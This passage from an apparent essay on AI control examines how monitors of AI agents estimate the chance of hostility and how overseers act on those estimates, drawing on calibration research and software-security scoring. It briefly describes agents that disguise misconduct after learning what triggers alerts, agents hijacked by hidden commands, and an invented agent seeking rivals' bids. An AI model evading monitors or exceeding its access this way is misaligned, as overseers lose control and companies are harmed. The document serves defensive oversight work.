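The third method uses the probabilities that a language model gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before writing one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a version that uses the probabilities for the first digit after "0.". Suppose the digit 1 has a 70 per cent chance and the digit 2 has a 30 per cent chance. The method counts 1 as 15 per cent and 2 as 25 per cent, the midpoints of their ranges, and takes the weighted average,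 which is 18 per cent.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated ones are not, or the reverse. An overseer therefore needs test results for the method the monitor uses. Stated probabilities also depend on the prompt's wording. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), switching between equivalent prompts moved 4.0 to 9.1 per cent of answers across an 80 per cent confidence threshold. Asking again was a poor safeguard, because a DeepSeek model repeated four of its nine errors in all three further runs.

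Counting verdicts causes another problem, because a verdict depends on both a probability and a threshold. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) compared strict and lenient instructions for four models that judged safety. The lenient instructions changed between 32 and 70.5 per cent of the verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. Suppose a monitor is told to flag any agent with more than a 5 per cent chance of being hostile. If it puts the chance at 12 per cent, it should flag the agent in all ten runs, and a developer who counted the flags would wrongly report a 100 per cent chance that the agent is hostile.

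### How accurate are the numbers?

Researchers often test models with the Brier score, which Mandel and Barnes also used for the Canadian analysts' forecasts. In this case, the score is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the agent is hostile and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a monitor gives three agents probabilities of 80, 30 and 10 per cent, and only the first is hostile. The squared gaps are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, so the score is 0.047. If only the second had been hostile, the score would have been 0.38.

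*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) included a very hard academic exam in its tests. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) and *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

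| Task | Models' Brier scores | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.103 to 0.367 (15 models) | 0.1875 for guessing at random and saying "25 per cent" |
| Very hard exam | 0.332 to 0.791 (ten models) | 0.25 for saying "50 per cent" every time |
| Market questions, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* | 0.18 to 0.22 (five models) | About the same for market prices |
| Market questions, the other test | 0.227 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.15 to 0.20 for the best human forecasters on similar questions |

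Each row used different questions, so the scores can't be compared between rows. Five of the 15 models in the first row scored worse than random guessing with confidence set to the true chance of being right. On the exam, all ten models would have scored better if their stated confidence had always been 50 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average. Overconfidence on hard questions is a bad sign for a monitor, because overseers mostly need help with unclear cases.

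The forecasting results are better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a system that matched expert forecasters by searching for evidence, combining several runs and statistically correcting the resulting probabilities. Developers have since released stronger models than most of those in the table, and the newest may well be better calibrated, although the worst model in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test was one of Google's most recent. Small models, which are cheap enough to monitor every session, are a particular worry. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they are right.

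Medical triage is closer to a monitor's work. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5, written descriptions of patients and asked how likely each was to need emergency care. The models gave a patient who needed it a higher probability than one who didn't 95 to 99 per cent of the time, but most were poorly calibrated. A monitor like this could show an overseer which alerts to read first, but the overseer couldn't safely compare its percentages with a 5 per cent threshold.

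### Probability words

Models have improved at using probability words. In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) found that GPT-2 did no better than chance at telling a suitable word from an unsuitable one. In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) found that GPT-4's readings differed from people's for 12 of 17 terms, though not for "almost certain" or "about even".

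*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers that 19 models gave for 11 expressions of probability with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, but gave most of them higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 per cent for models and 37 per cent for people. A model may therefore write "unlikely" for a probability higher than its reader will assume, leading the reader to underestimate the threat.

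Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, then asked in a separate conversation what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were within 4.5 points of the original number on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's were within 6.6. Four small models missed by more than 25 points, which is worse than answering "50" every time.

An average error of 4.5 points matters little around 60 per cent, but it could easily push a 3 per cent estimate above the filing overseer's threshold of 5 per cent. A fixed scale can also be too coarse. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses one that labels everything from 0 to 10 per cent "No chance". Intelligence readers also disagree about what such words mean, so a monitor has little reason to use them without a number.

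### When hostility is rare

Suppose that one session in 10,000 is hostile, and that a monitor flags 90 per cent of hostile sessions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. In a million sessions, it would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged sessions (0.9 per cent) are hostile. In a test where half the sessions were hostile, 99 per cent of the same monitor's flags would be correct.

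If the filing overseer suspended an agent because of one of these flags, the suspension would cost £5,000 and avoid an average loss of about £890. For the filing overseer, a flag alone would justify suspension only if the monitor flagged no more than 0.17 per cent of harmless sessions. For the payroll overseer, the limit is 0.014 per cent. A second, equally accurate monitor could help. If the two made mistakes independently, a session that both flagged would have a 45 per cent chance of being hostile, which is above both overseers' thresholds. The second monitor's agreement would add no evidence if it repeated the first one's mistakes.

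A suspicion score needs the same correction. If a monitor's scores are calibrated on a test set, the adjusted odds are

stated odds × (odds of hostility in real use / odds of hostility in the test set)

If half the cases in the test set are hostile but only one in 10,000 is hostile in real use, a score of 95 per cent becomes a probability of 0.19 per cent after adjusting for the real rate, and a score of 99 per cent becomes 1 per cent. A score must be above 99.8 per cent to reach the filing overseer's threshold. A monitor that reports only whole percentages below 100 could never justify a suspension, however strong the evidence.

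*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested monitors on invented sequences of actions, stopping each one before any openly unethical step. The researchers assumed that 8 per cent were unethical, the closest figure they had from real use. At that rate, Gemma 3 27B missed 14 per cent of the unethical sequences, and only 35 per cent of its flags were correct. If one sequence in 10,000 were unethical, about one flag in 1,600 would be correct.

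GPT-5.4 missed 31 per cent of hostile sessions but raised no false alarms at the 8 per cent rate. This does not show how it would perform when hostility is rare, because a monitor that wrongly flags 0.6 per cent of harmless sessions still has a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms in 500 of them. If such a monitor had GPT-5.4's detection rate and one session in 10,000 were hostile, only about 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. These monitors might do better on whole sessions, because predicting misconduct before it happens is harder than recognising it in a complete record.

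### Do the stakes change the estimate?

A monitor might give a higher probability when told in its instructions that sabotage would be disastrous. This would build caution into the estimate and cause all the problems described earlier. Researchers have tested for similar effects, with mixed results.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, asked six small models about events such as whether a student would drop out. The models first gave a probability from the evidence alone. In a new conversation, they saw the same evidence, were told how bad each kind of error would be, and gave a probability again. When the models were asked for direct answers, their probabilities moved by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. Training the models to keep their original estimates reduced this to between 2 and 12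 points. The researchers measured the size of the shift but not its direction, so it is unclear whether the models became more cautious.

Wang and colleagues varied the penalty for a wrong answer from a tenth of the reward for a right one to a hundred times the reward, and the models' stated confidence barely changed. They tested different models and asked about confidence in the model's own answer instead of the probability of an outside event. Either difference could explain the conflict.

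A monitor's judgments may also depend on the consequences for the system under review. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) had three models judge the same responses with and without a sentence about what would happen to the model that wrote them. In the largest shift, one judge flagged 33.1 per cent of borderline responses without the sentence, but 23.3 per cent when told that high scores would lead to the other model's release to millions of users. That judge wrote out its reasoning, and a keyword search of 4,560 judgments found no mention of the added sentence. Because the judges gave verdicts instead of probabilities, the sentence could have changed their threshold for flagging a response and not their estimate.

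None of these experiments asked a monitor for the probability that an agent was hostile. A direct test could use several hundred recorded sessions with known outcomes. Researchers would ask for the probability in separate conversations, each with one of these additions to the instructions:

- nothing
- a statement that a miss would be very costly
- a statement that a false alarm would be very costly
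- a statement that the company will shut down any agent the monitor reports
- an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

They would repeat each version to measure random variation and record whether the probabilities rose or fell. If the probabilities rose when misses were more harmful and fell when false alarms were, the monitor would be letting the harm from errors influence its estimates.

In the meantime, developers can ask the monitor for a probability without mentioning costs and have ordinary software compare it with the threshold. This also avoids decisions that contradict the model's own probability. In Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, between a quarter and half of the untrained models' direct decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer. But leaving out the costs can't hide them completely, because a monitor that reads a payroll agent's session can see that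 the agent is handling payroll.

### Why monitors are hard to calibrate

Developers usually have few confirmed cases of hostility. Suppose a monitor gives each of 100 agents a 5 per cent chance of being hostile. Even if the monitor is perfectly calibrated, anywhere from 2 to 9 of the agents could easily prove hostile, so one such batch isn't enough to tell whether the estimate is accurate or the true rate is nearly twice as high.

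Staged cases can make up for a shortage of real ones, but they may not resemble them. GPT-5-mini wrote the sequences in *PreAct-Bench*, and monitors did worse on those whose individual steps looked more innocent. A monitor's results therefore depend partly on how well the misconduct in a test is disguised. A real agent might disguise it better, especially if it has learned which actions lead to alerts. The detection rate measured in earlier tests would then be too high, and a low score from the monitor would be less reassuring than before.

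The base rate can also change when a company adopts a new model. If hostile sessions became ten times as common, a session flagged by the monitor in the million-session example would have an 8 per cent chance of being hostile, up from 0.9 per cent. The filing overseer should then suspend flagged agents, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

A monitor may also lack local knowledge. Staff might call a list of cancelled orders a "kill list", for example. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models on words whose special meanings they hadn't been given. DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence was lower for a wrong answer than for a right one only about 62 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Once the model had the definitions, its confidence was a good guide to its errors. A company should therefore give its monitor a glossary, but this may not always be enough.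 In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 safety judges and found that they seldom changed an evaluation when the context conflicted with their existing standard of safety.

### Correcting and checking the estimates

The most direct remedy is to compare past scores with confirmed outcomes and correct the scores to match. A common method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, to the labelled cases:

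corrected odds = b × (stated odds)^a

If a monitor is overconfident, a will be below 1. With a at 0.5 and b at 1, a stated 90 per cent becomes 75 per cent, and a stated 10 per cent becomes 25 per cent. Changing b moves all the estimates up or down, so it can correct for the base rate. The method fits only two numbers, so it suits a monitor with few confirmed cases, but it can't fix a monitor that ranks cases in the wrong order.

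Developers can also train the model itself. The training method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* cut the Brier score on unfamiliar kinds of question from 0.312 to 0.228, using token probabilities. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues suggest a simpler repair for triage, choosing the threshold on the uncorrected scores that gives the lowest decision loss in locally reviewed cases. This works for one overseer, but it doesn't produce a probability that others can use.

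Developers can find false alarms by reviewing flagged sessions, but to find misses they have to audit sessions that the monitor didn't flag. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses "false omission rate" for the share of unflagged cases that are harmful. In the million-session example this rate is about one in 99,000, so a random audit of 1,000 unflagged sessions would have only a 1 per cent chance of finding a hostile one. If the audit found none, developers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below about 0.3 per cent, which would still allow nearly 3,000 missed hostile sessions.

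Auditors can find more misses by concentrating on sessions that scored just below the flagging threshold. If they check one in ten of those, each hostile session they find represents about ten hostile sessions in that group. They should still sample some low-scoring sessions at random, because sessions from an agent that has learned to look harmless will be among them. AI reviewers can read far more sessions than people can, but a reviewer built on the same model as the monitor may miss the same cases.

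Developers should also score every report once its outcome is known. For each report, they need to record the probability, the version of the monitor, what the overseer did and what an investigation found. If the probabilities in 400 reports add up to 32 but only 12 agents prove hostile, the estimates were too high. Some outcomes will stay unknown, and developers can count those agents first as hostile and then as harmless to see how much the score changes.

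The Brier score across all sessions is a poor summary of a monitor's performance when hostile sessions are rare. If one session in 10,000 is hostile, a monitor that gives every session a zero probability of hostility scores 0.0001. The monitor that catches 90 per cent of hostile sessions, with its probabilities corrected, scores almost the same, at 0.000099. Developers therefore need to report the miss rate and the calibration of flagged cases separately.

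Developers also have to repeat some of this work whenever they replace the monitor's underlying model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends running the new model on a fixed set of reference cases before it scores anything important. If all its scores have moved up or down together, a new correction is enough. If the cases now rank in a different order, developers have to rescore old cases with the new model, because no single correction can restore the original order.

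## What should an AI monitor's report of suspected hostility say?

Once developers have calibrated a monitor as well as they can, they still have to decide what to give the overseer besides the probability. Suppose a manufacturer lets suppliers' AI agents connect to its purchasing system and uses its own monitor to read the exchanges. Just before 1 p.m., a supplier's agent starts asking for the contents of a folder of rival suppliers' bids. The agent can't open the folder yet, but at 5 p.m. the manufacturer will give suppliers access to the shared workspace that contains it, because they need the technical drawings stored there. Moving the bids elsewhere would take a week. The monitor could send the overseer this report.

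| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conduct observed | Between 12.50 and 1.05 p.m., the supplier's agent asked three times for the list of files in the bids folder. The system refused each time. Transcript attached. |
| Intent inferred | The requests fit a search for rivals' prices. Nothing shows whether anyone at the supplier ordered it. |
| Innocent explanations | Looking for the supplier's own old bid, which is in the same folder: about 60 per cent. A fault or other harmless cause: about 28 per cent. |
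| Probability | About 12 per cent that the agent, if it stays connected, will copy a rival's bid or try to before 5 p.m. tomorrow. Base rate: 2 per cent. |
| Confidence | A two-hour log check would move the estimate to 52 or 3 per cent. |
| Harm if true | £100,000, on the purchasing department's figures. |
| Options | Leave the agent connected: orders continue. Check the logs: £1,000 of staff time. Disconnect the agent: takes 15 minutes, protects the bids and stops orders from this supplier. |
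| Deadline | Order the log check by 2.45 p.m., or disconnect by 4.45. If nobody answers, the agent stays connected. |

The case and its figures are invented, and the format is a proposal. Research supports several parts of the format, but most of that research is on intelligence officials, pilots and software security, not people overseeing AI agents.

### Conduct, intent and innocent explanations

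The overseer can check the conduct against the transcript, but the intent is an inference and may be wrong even if the transcript is complete, as with the model that attacked real people during the British hacking test.

A report should take particular care over intent when the agent belongs to another company. The supplier's staff might have told the agent to look for rivals' prices, it might have done so unprompted, or an outsider might have hijacked it with commands hidden in a document. Disconnecting the agent protects the bids in every case, but cancelling the supplier's contract makes sense only if its staff are to blame. If staff are behind a third of such attempts, a 12 per cent chance that the agent was looking for rivals' prices means a 4 per cent chance that staff were behind it. An overseer considering whether to accuse the supplier needs the lower figure.

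Some evidence supports listing innocent explanations with their probabilities. The officials surveyed in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* tended to overestimate the chance of whichever statement they saw. Requiring the probabilities of all the explanations to add up to 100 per cent should limit this, but developers would have to test whether it also improves a language model's estimates.

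The overseer can also see from the list which facts matter most. If the supplier had no old bid in the folder, the 60 per cent explanation would be ruled out, and the chance of theft would rise from 12 to 30 per cent (12 out of the remaining 40).

### The probability

If the report gave the probability that "the agent is hostile", the overseer and the supplier could argue for months about whether it was. But the workspace logs every copy, so they will be able to check whether the agent tried to copy a rival's bid before the 5 p.m. deadline tomorrow. The estimate includes the condition "if it stays connected" so that a theft the overseer prevents by disconnecting the agent doesn't count against it.

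The estimate comes from 1,000 earlier sessions with suppliers' agents.

| | Asked for restricted files | Didn't ask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to copy a rival's bid | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Didn't try | 59 | 921 | 980 |

Of the 67 agents that asked for restricted files, eight went on to try to copy a bid, which is 12 per cent. The same figure follows from the base rate. Such requests came from 40 per cent of the hostile agents and 6 per cent of the others, so they are about 6.7 times as likely from a hostile agent. The odds before the requests were 2 to 98, and

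2/98 × 6.7 = 0.137

0.137 / 1.137 = 12 per cent

Giving the base rate lets overseers adjust the estimate to their own circumstances. At a company where 1 session in 200 ends in an attempted theft, the same requests would mean a 3 per cent chance of an attempt.

The estimate includes the word "about" because it rests on only eight cases, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 6 to 22 per cent.

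### Confidence as possible movement

*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) divides confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and how far new information could change the estimate. In one experiment, each of these had its own effect on how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. In another, inexperienced forecasters could tell the three apart. People can evidently understand the distinctions, though that doesn't prove the distinctions improve their decisions.

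The monitor's report focuses on how far the estimate could move, because that helps the overseer decide whether to wait. Suppose staff can search last month's logs for requests that name rival suppliers. In past cases, this check was positive for 80 per cent of hostile agents and 10 per cent of innocent ones. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of hostility by 8, and a negative one multiplies them by 20/90, or 0.22. If the initial probability is 12 per cent (odds of 12 to 88), it rises to 52 per cent after a positive result or falls to 3 per cent after a negative one.

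Suppose the same report goes to overseers at three factories. One has plenty of parts in stock, so disconnecting the supplier would cost it £5,000. Another has a week's stock and would lose £20,000. The third would have to stop its production line and would lose £40,000. Disconnection would prevent a loss of £100,000 at each factory, so the three action thresholds are 5, 20 and 40 per cent.

| Overseer's threshold | Now (12 per cent) | After a positive check (52 per cent) | After a negative check (3 per cent) |
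|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | Disconnect | Disconnect | Leave connected |
| 20 per cent | Leave connected | Disconnect | Leave connected |
| 40 per cent | Leave connected | Disconnect | Leave connected |

They disagree about what to do at 12 per cent, but they would agree after either result of the check. They can also each calculate what the check is worth. Without it, the overseer with the 20 per cent threshold leaves the agent connected, at an average loss of £12,000. The check has an 18.4 per cent chance of being positive, so disconnecting after a positive result costs £3,680 on average. Hostile agents that the check misses add an average of £2,400. The total is £6,080, so the check saves £5,920 before subtracting its own cost.

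The same calculation gives £1,680 for the overseer with the 5 per cent threshold and £2,240 for the one with the 40 per cent threshold. The check costs £1,000, so all three should order it.

If a weaker check were positive for 30 per cent of hostile agents and still for 10 per cent of innocent ones, a positive result would raise the estimate to 29 per cent and a negative result would lower it to 10 per cent. Only the overseer with the 20 per cent threshold would have reason to wait for this check, because neither result would move the estimate across the other two overseers' thresholds.

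### Harm, options and deadline

The purchasing department supplied the £100,000 figure, and the report cites the department so that an overseer with a better figure can use that instead. Developers shouldn't leave the monitor to guess the harm, because exaggerating the harm would press the overseer to act just as effectively as exaggerating the probability.

The options describe how each response would affect the threat and the flow of orders. They don't include the cost of a stopped order, which differs between the factories and is better known to the overseers than to the monitor. The report doesn't recommend an option, partly because wrong instructions did more damage than wrong descriptions in the experiments on aircraft icing.

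The check takes two hours and disconnection takes 15 minutes, so an overseer who wants to do both before 5 p.m. has to start by 2.45. An overseer with the 20 per cent threshold who misses that deadline would lose £4,920 on average, which is what the check would have saved, net of its own cost. The deadlines are a proposal based on what warning officers recommend.

### How software security divides the work

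Companies learn of far more flaws in their software than they can fix. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) helps them choose by estimating the probability that attackers will try to use a particular flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes new scores every day. The scores don't measure how much damage an attack would do, and Risk Based Prioritization's *EPSS Thresholds* points out that FIRST can't tell users which threshold for fixing a flaw suits them.

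Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) to help organisations decide how to respond to a software flaw. An organisation answers a few questions, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw, how much control it gives them and how much the organisation's work depends on the affected system. A decision tree turns the answers into an action. The version from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has four actions: Track, Track*, Attend and Act. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the usual schedule, and "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible.

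Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, applied CISA's tree to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed in 2024. Attackers were known to have used 13 of them. The recommended actions for those 13 depended on how much was at stake for the organisation.

| Stakes | Track | Attend | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Medium | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 13 |

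The evidence about each flaw is the same in every row, as it was for the three factories. However, SSVC sorts flaws by whether attackers are using them, a method of attack is public, or neither, rather than by comparing a probability with a threshold. A member of FIRST's special interest group on EPSS suggested using a high EPSS score to help choose between these categories. The suggestion appeared in a critique of EPSS published by CERT/CC (2022), the institute's centre for coordinating responses to security flaws.

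EPSS seems to give well-calibrated estimates. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) tested the third version of EPSS on attacks in December 2022 and found that predicted and actual rates matched closely. The Brier score was 0.0162. The paper's figures imply that attackers tried to use about 4 per cent of all known flaws that month, so giving every flaw a 4 per cent chance would have scored about 0.039.

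Koscinski and colleagues are much more critical. They found that only 19.9 per cent of 1,226 flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws had ever scored 50 per cent or more on EPSS before CISA listed them. But this doesn't show that the probabilities were wrong. If 10,000 flaws each have a 2 per cent chance of attack, about 200 will be attacked, and none of them will have had a high score. Empirical Security, which builds EPSS, likewise argues in *Probability and Prediction* that predictions can be tested only as a large set that includes flaws nobody attacked.

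Anyone who waited for a score of 50 per cent before fixing a flaw would have been too late for four in five of these flaws. Also, 22 per cent of the flaws had no score before CISA listed them.

Readers can also easily misunderstand which event EPSS predicts. CERT/CC's critique argued that "exploited in the wild" meant an alert from intrusion sensors on the networks of certain security companies' customers, and that these sensors had detection rules for only about a tenth of known flaws. The third version of EPSS counted any recorded attempt, even if it failed or the target didn't have the flaw.

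A 12 per cent score therefore doesn't mean that any particular company has a 12 per cent chance of a break-in. If attackers try a flaw on only 1 in 50 of the companies that have it, each company's chance of an attempt is about 0.24 per cent. This is why the monitor's report specifies one agent, one workspace and one kind of act.

GitHub (2024), a site where programmers share code, shows each software flaw's EPSS score with a percentile, and gives the example of a 90.534 per cent chance of exploitation within 30 days. Including the time window is good practice, but nobody can use the last three digits. The percentile helps readers rank flaws, but they shouldn't compare it with an action threshold. When most flaws are very unlikely to be exploited, a flaw can rank above 95 per cent of the others and still be unlikely to be exploited.

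Language models may not be reliable enough to answer SSVC's questions. *FORGE* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the models' answers were consistently too high and agreed poorly with experts' answers. This is another reason to base the harm stated in a monitor's report on the company's own records.

### No time to ask

Suppose that the supplier's agent makes the same requests at 3 a.m. on a night when the workspace is already open. It could copy a bid in seconds, so the overseer has to decide in advance. At the factory that can't do without the parts, nobody places orders at night, and disconnecting the agent until morning would cost only £5,000. The overseer could leave this instruction:

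- From 8 p.m. to 7 a.m., disconnect any supplier's agent with more than a 5 per cent chance of trying to copy a rival's bid.
- At other times, ask me. If there is no time to ask, disconnect above 40 per cent.
- This instruction expires on 31 March.

An estimate of 12 per cent would then lead to disconnection at 3 a.m. but not at 3 p.m. Before signing the instruction, the overseer should check how it would have applied to past cases. If a third of the 67 agents that asked for restricted files did so at night, the instruction would have led to about 22 disconnections, costing £110,000. Two or three of those agents would have been attempting theft, and stopping them would have saved about £264,000 on average.

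The US government now uses rules set in advance for fixing software. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), an order to civilian federal agencies, bases the deadline for fixing a flaw on four facts:

- whether the affected machine is exposed to the public internet
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue
- whether attackers can automate the whole attack
- whether the attack gives them total control of the machine.

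CISA publishes the facts about each flaw, and each agency works out whether its own machine is exposed. The security company Tenable explains that the 16 combinations of answers lead to five levels of urgency. At the most urgent level, agencies have three days to fix the flaw and must also look for signs of a break-in.

This rule leaves agencies less choice than the factory overseer has. None of the four questions is about how important the machine is, so an agency can't choose a later deadline on the grounds that it has little to lose. The rule also ignores probability. Until CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue, a 90 per cent chance that it will be exploited next month counts the same as a 1 per cent chance.

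Even yes-or-no facts can be disputed. runZero, another security company, asks whether a machine counts as exposed when the firewall protecting it has a flaw of its own. An overseer's instruction to a monitor needs to define its terms clearly, because nobody will be available overnight to interpret it.

It is too early to know how well CISA's rule works, because agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new deadlines, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. Earlier experience suggests that many organisations will struggle to meet them. Tenable cites a Verizon report which found that organisations had completely fixed only 26 per cent of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. A monitor that can disconnect an agent by itself avoids that problem, although someone still has to reconnect any agents it disconnected by mistake.

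### Too many reports

The overseer can't read a report on every session, so they need to agree a reporting threshold with the monitor's developers. Suppose they set it at 5 per cent, and the requests for restricted files are the only useful evidence. The overseer would receive reports on 67 of the 1,000 sessions, including eight of the 20 attempted thefts. The other 12 would be among the 933 unreported sessions, each of which had only a 1.3 per cent chance of involving an attempt.

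The 5 per cent reporting threshold may still be right. In a session with a 1.3 per cent chance of attempted theft, the log check would save an overseer who acts at 5 per cent only about £480 on average, which is less than the check costs. But the overseer should know about the attempted thefts that probably go unreported. Each batch of reports could end with a line such as "933 sessions fell below the 5 per cent reporting threshold. About 12 of them probably involved an attempted theft." Any monitor with calibrated probabilities can produce the estimate of 12 by adding up the probabilities for the unreported sessions.

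Research on EPSS shows how much the choice of score and threshold affects workload. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* compares EPSS with CVSS, a widely used severity score from 0 to 10.

| Rule | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of those that attackers tried to use | Share of attacked flaws that the rule covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPSS of 36 per cent or more | 3.5 per cent | 78.5 per cent | 67.8 per cent |
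| CVSS of 9.7 or more | 13.7 per cent | 6.5 per cent | 32.3 per cent |

These differences matter because companies fix an average of only about 15.5 per cent of their open flaws in a month, according to the paper. Its 36 per cent threshold gives equal weight to avoiding wasted work and covering the attacked flaws. A hospital that would suffer badly from an attack should use a lower threshold.

A more recent test was less favourable to EPSS. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) imagined a company that could examine only 5 per cent of new flaws, 30 days after publication, and counted how many of the selected flaws CISA added to its catalogue over the next 180 days. Of the 40 flaws published between March and December 2025 that CISA added, EPSS selected 16 and CVSS five. Of the 11 published in the first three months of 2026, EPSS selected three and CVSS four.

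The 2026 result is weak evidence for CVSS because ties largely determined it. So many flaws had a severity score of 9.8 that the researchers had to break the tie by publication date. Other tie-breaking rules would have given CVSS anywhere from one to five. But EPSS also left out more than half of the flaws that mattered in both periods.

The test used the fourth version of EPSS. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fifth version, released in June 2026, is better at ranking attacked flaws above others. Its score is 0.633, up from 0.514 for the fourth version, where 1 is perfect.

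Monitors that use broad labels will have the same trouble with ties. If an overseer has time for 20 reports and the monitor has rated 60 cases "high", something other than the evidence will determine which 20 the overseer reads. Probabilities produce fewer ties, and the overseer can multiply each one by the harm at stake to read the most serious cases first.

### Overseers who want advice

Some overseers will ask the monitor what to do. It can answer in a separate entry below the others, which states the costs behind the advice:

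"I recommend ordering the log check. This assumes a theft would cost £100,000, disconnection £20,000 and the check £1,000. After 2.45 p.m., I recommend leaving the agent connected unless disconnecting it would cost you less than £12,000."

An overseer who faces different consequences can see whether the advice still applies. People in the road-salting experiment made better decisions with both advice and probabilities, which is some evidence for giving them together. Putting the advice last may encourage overseers to read the evidence before following the advice, but that is a guess.

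Advice to do nothing should include a time or event that would reopen the question. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* explains that the category "Defer" means not acting at present, not never acting. For the supplier's agent, the monitor could add, "Look again if it requests the folder again."

### Disagreement and small probabilities

Suppose the heads of security and purchasing share responsibility for the factory that would have to stop its production line. At a 12 per cent probability of hostility, the head of security wants to disconnect the agent and the head of purchasing doesn't. Before they discuss the case, each should write down a probability and the threshold at which they would disconnect the agent. If their probabilities differ, the log check may resolve the disagreement.

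If the managers' thresholds differ, they should compare the costs each has counted. The head of security may have counted only the £5,000 that the security team would spend on disconnection, and left out the £35,000 that the factory would lose on the production line. The company bears both costs, so the threshold should be 40 per cent. Some disagreements will remain, for example over how much the company's reputation is worth, so the company should name one person in advance who will make the decision if the managers still disagree at 4.45 p.m.

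Other overseers will understand the report and dismiss 12 per cent as too small to worry about, as the Israeli director-general dismissed a ten-point rise in the chance of war. One response is to show how small probabilities add up. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, did this with EPSS by converting the 30-day probability p into a probability for a whole year:

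1 − (1 − p)^(365/30)

For 113 flaws, the median probability rose from 3 per cent over 30 days to 35 per cent over a year. The researchers call their method naive because it assumes the probability stays the same all year. By similar arithmetic, an overseer who ignores 12 unrelated reports, each giving a 12 per cent probability of a real attempt, has a 78 per cent chance of ignoring at least one real attempt.

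The 78 per cent figure is accurate, but it could mislead an overseer who compared it with the cost of a single disconnection. Preventing every attempt would take 12 disconnections, so the overseer has to compare their total cost with the average loss from leaving the agents connected, which is £144,000. If the log check isn't available, disconnecting all 12 would cost £60,000 at the factory with the 5 per cent threshold, so its overseer should take every report seriously. At the factory with the 20 per cent threshold, it would cost £240,000, so that overseer would be right to leave all the agents connected, even though at least one would probably try to copy a bid.
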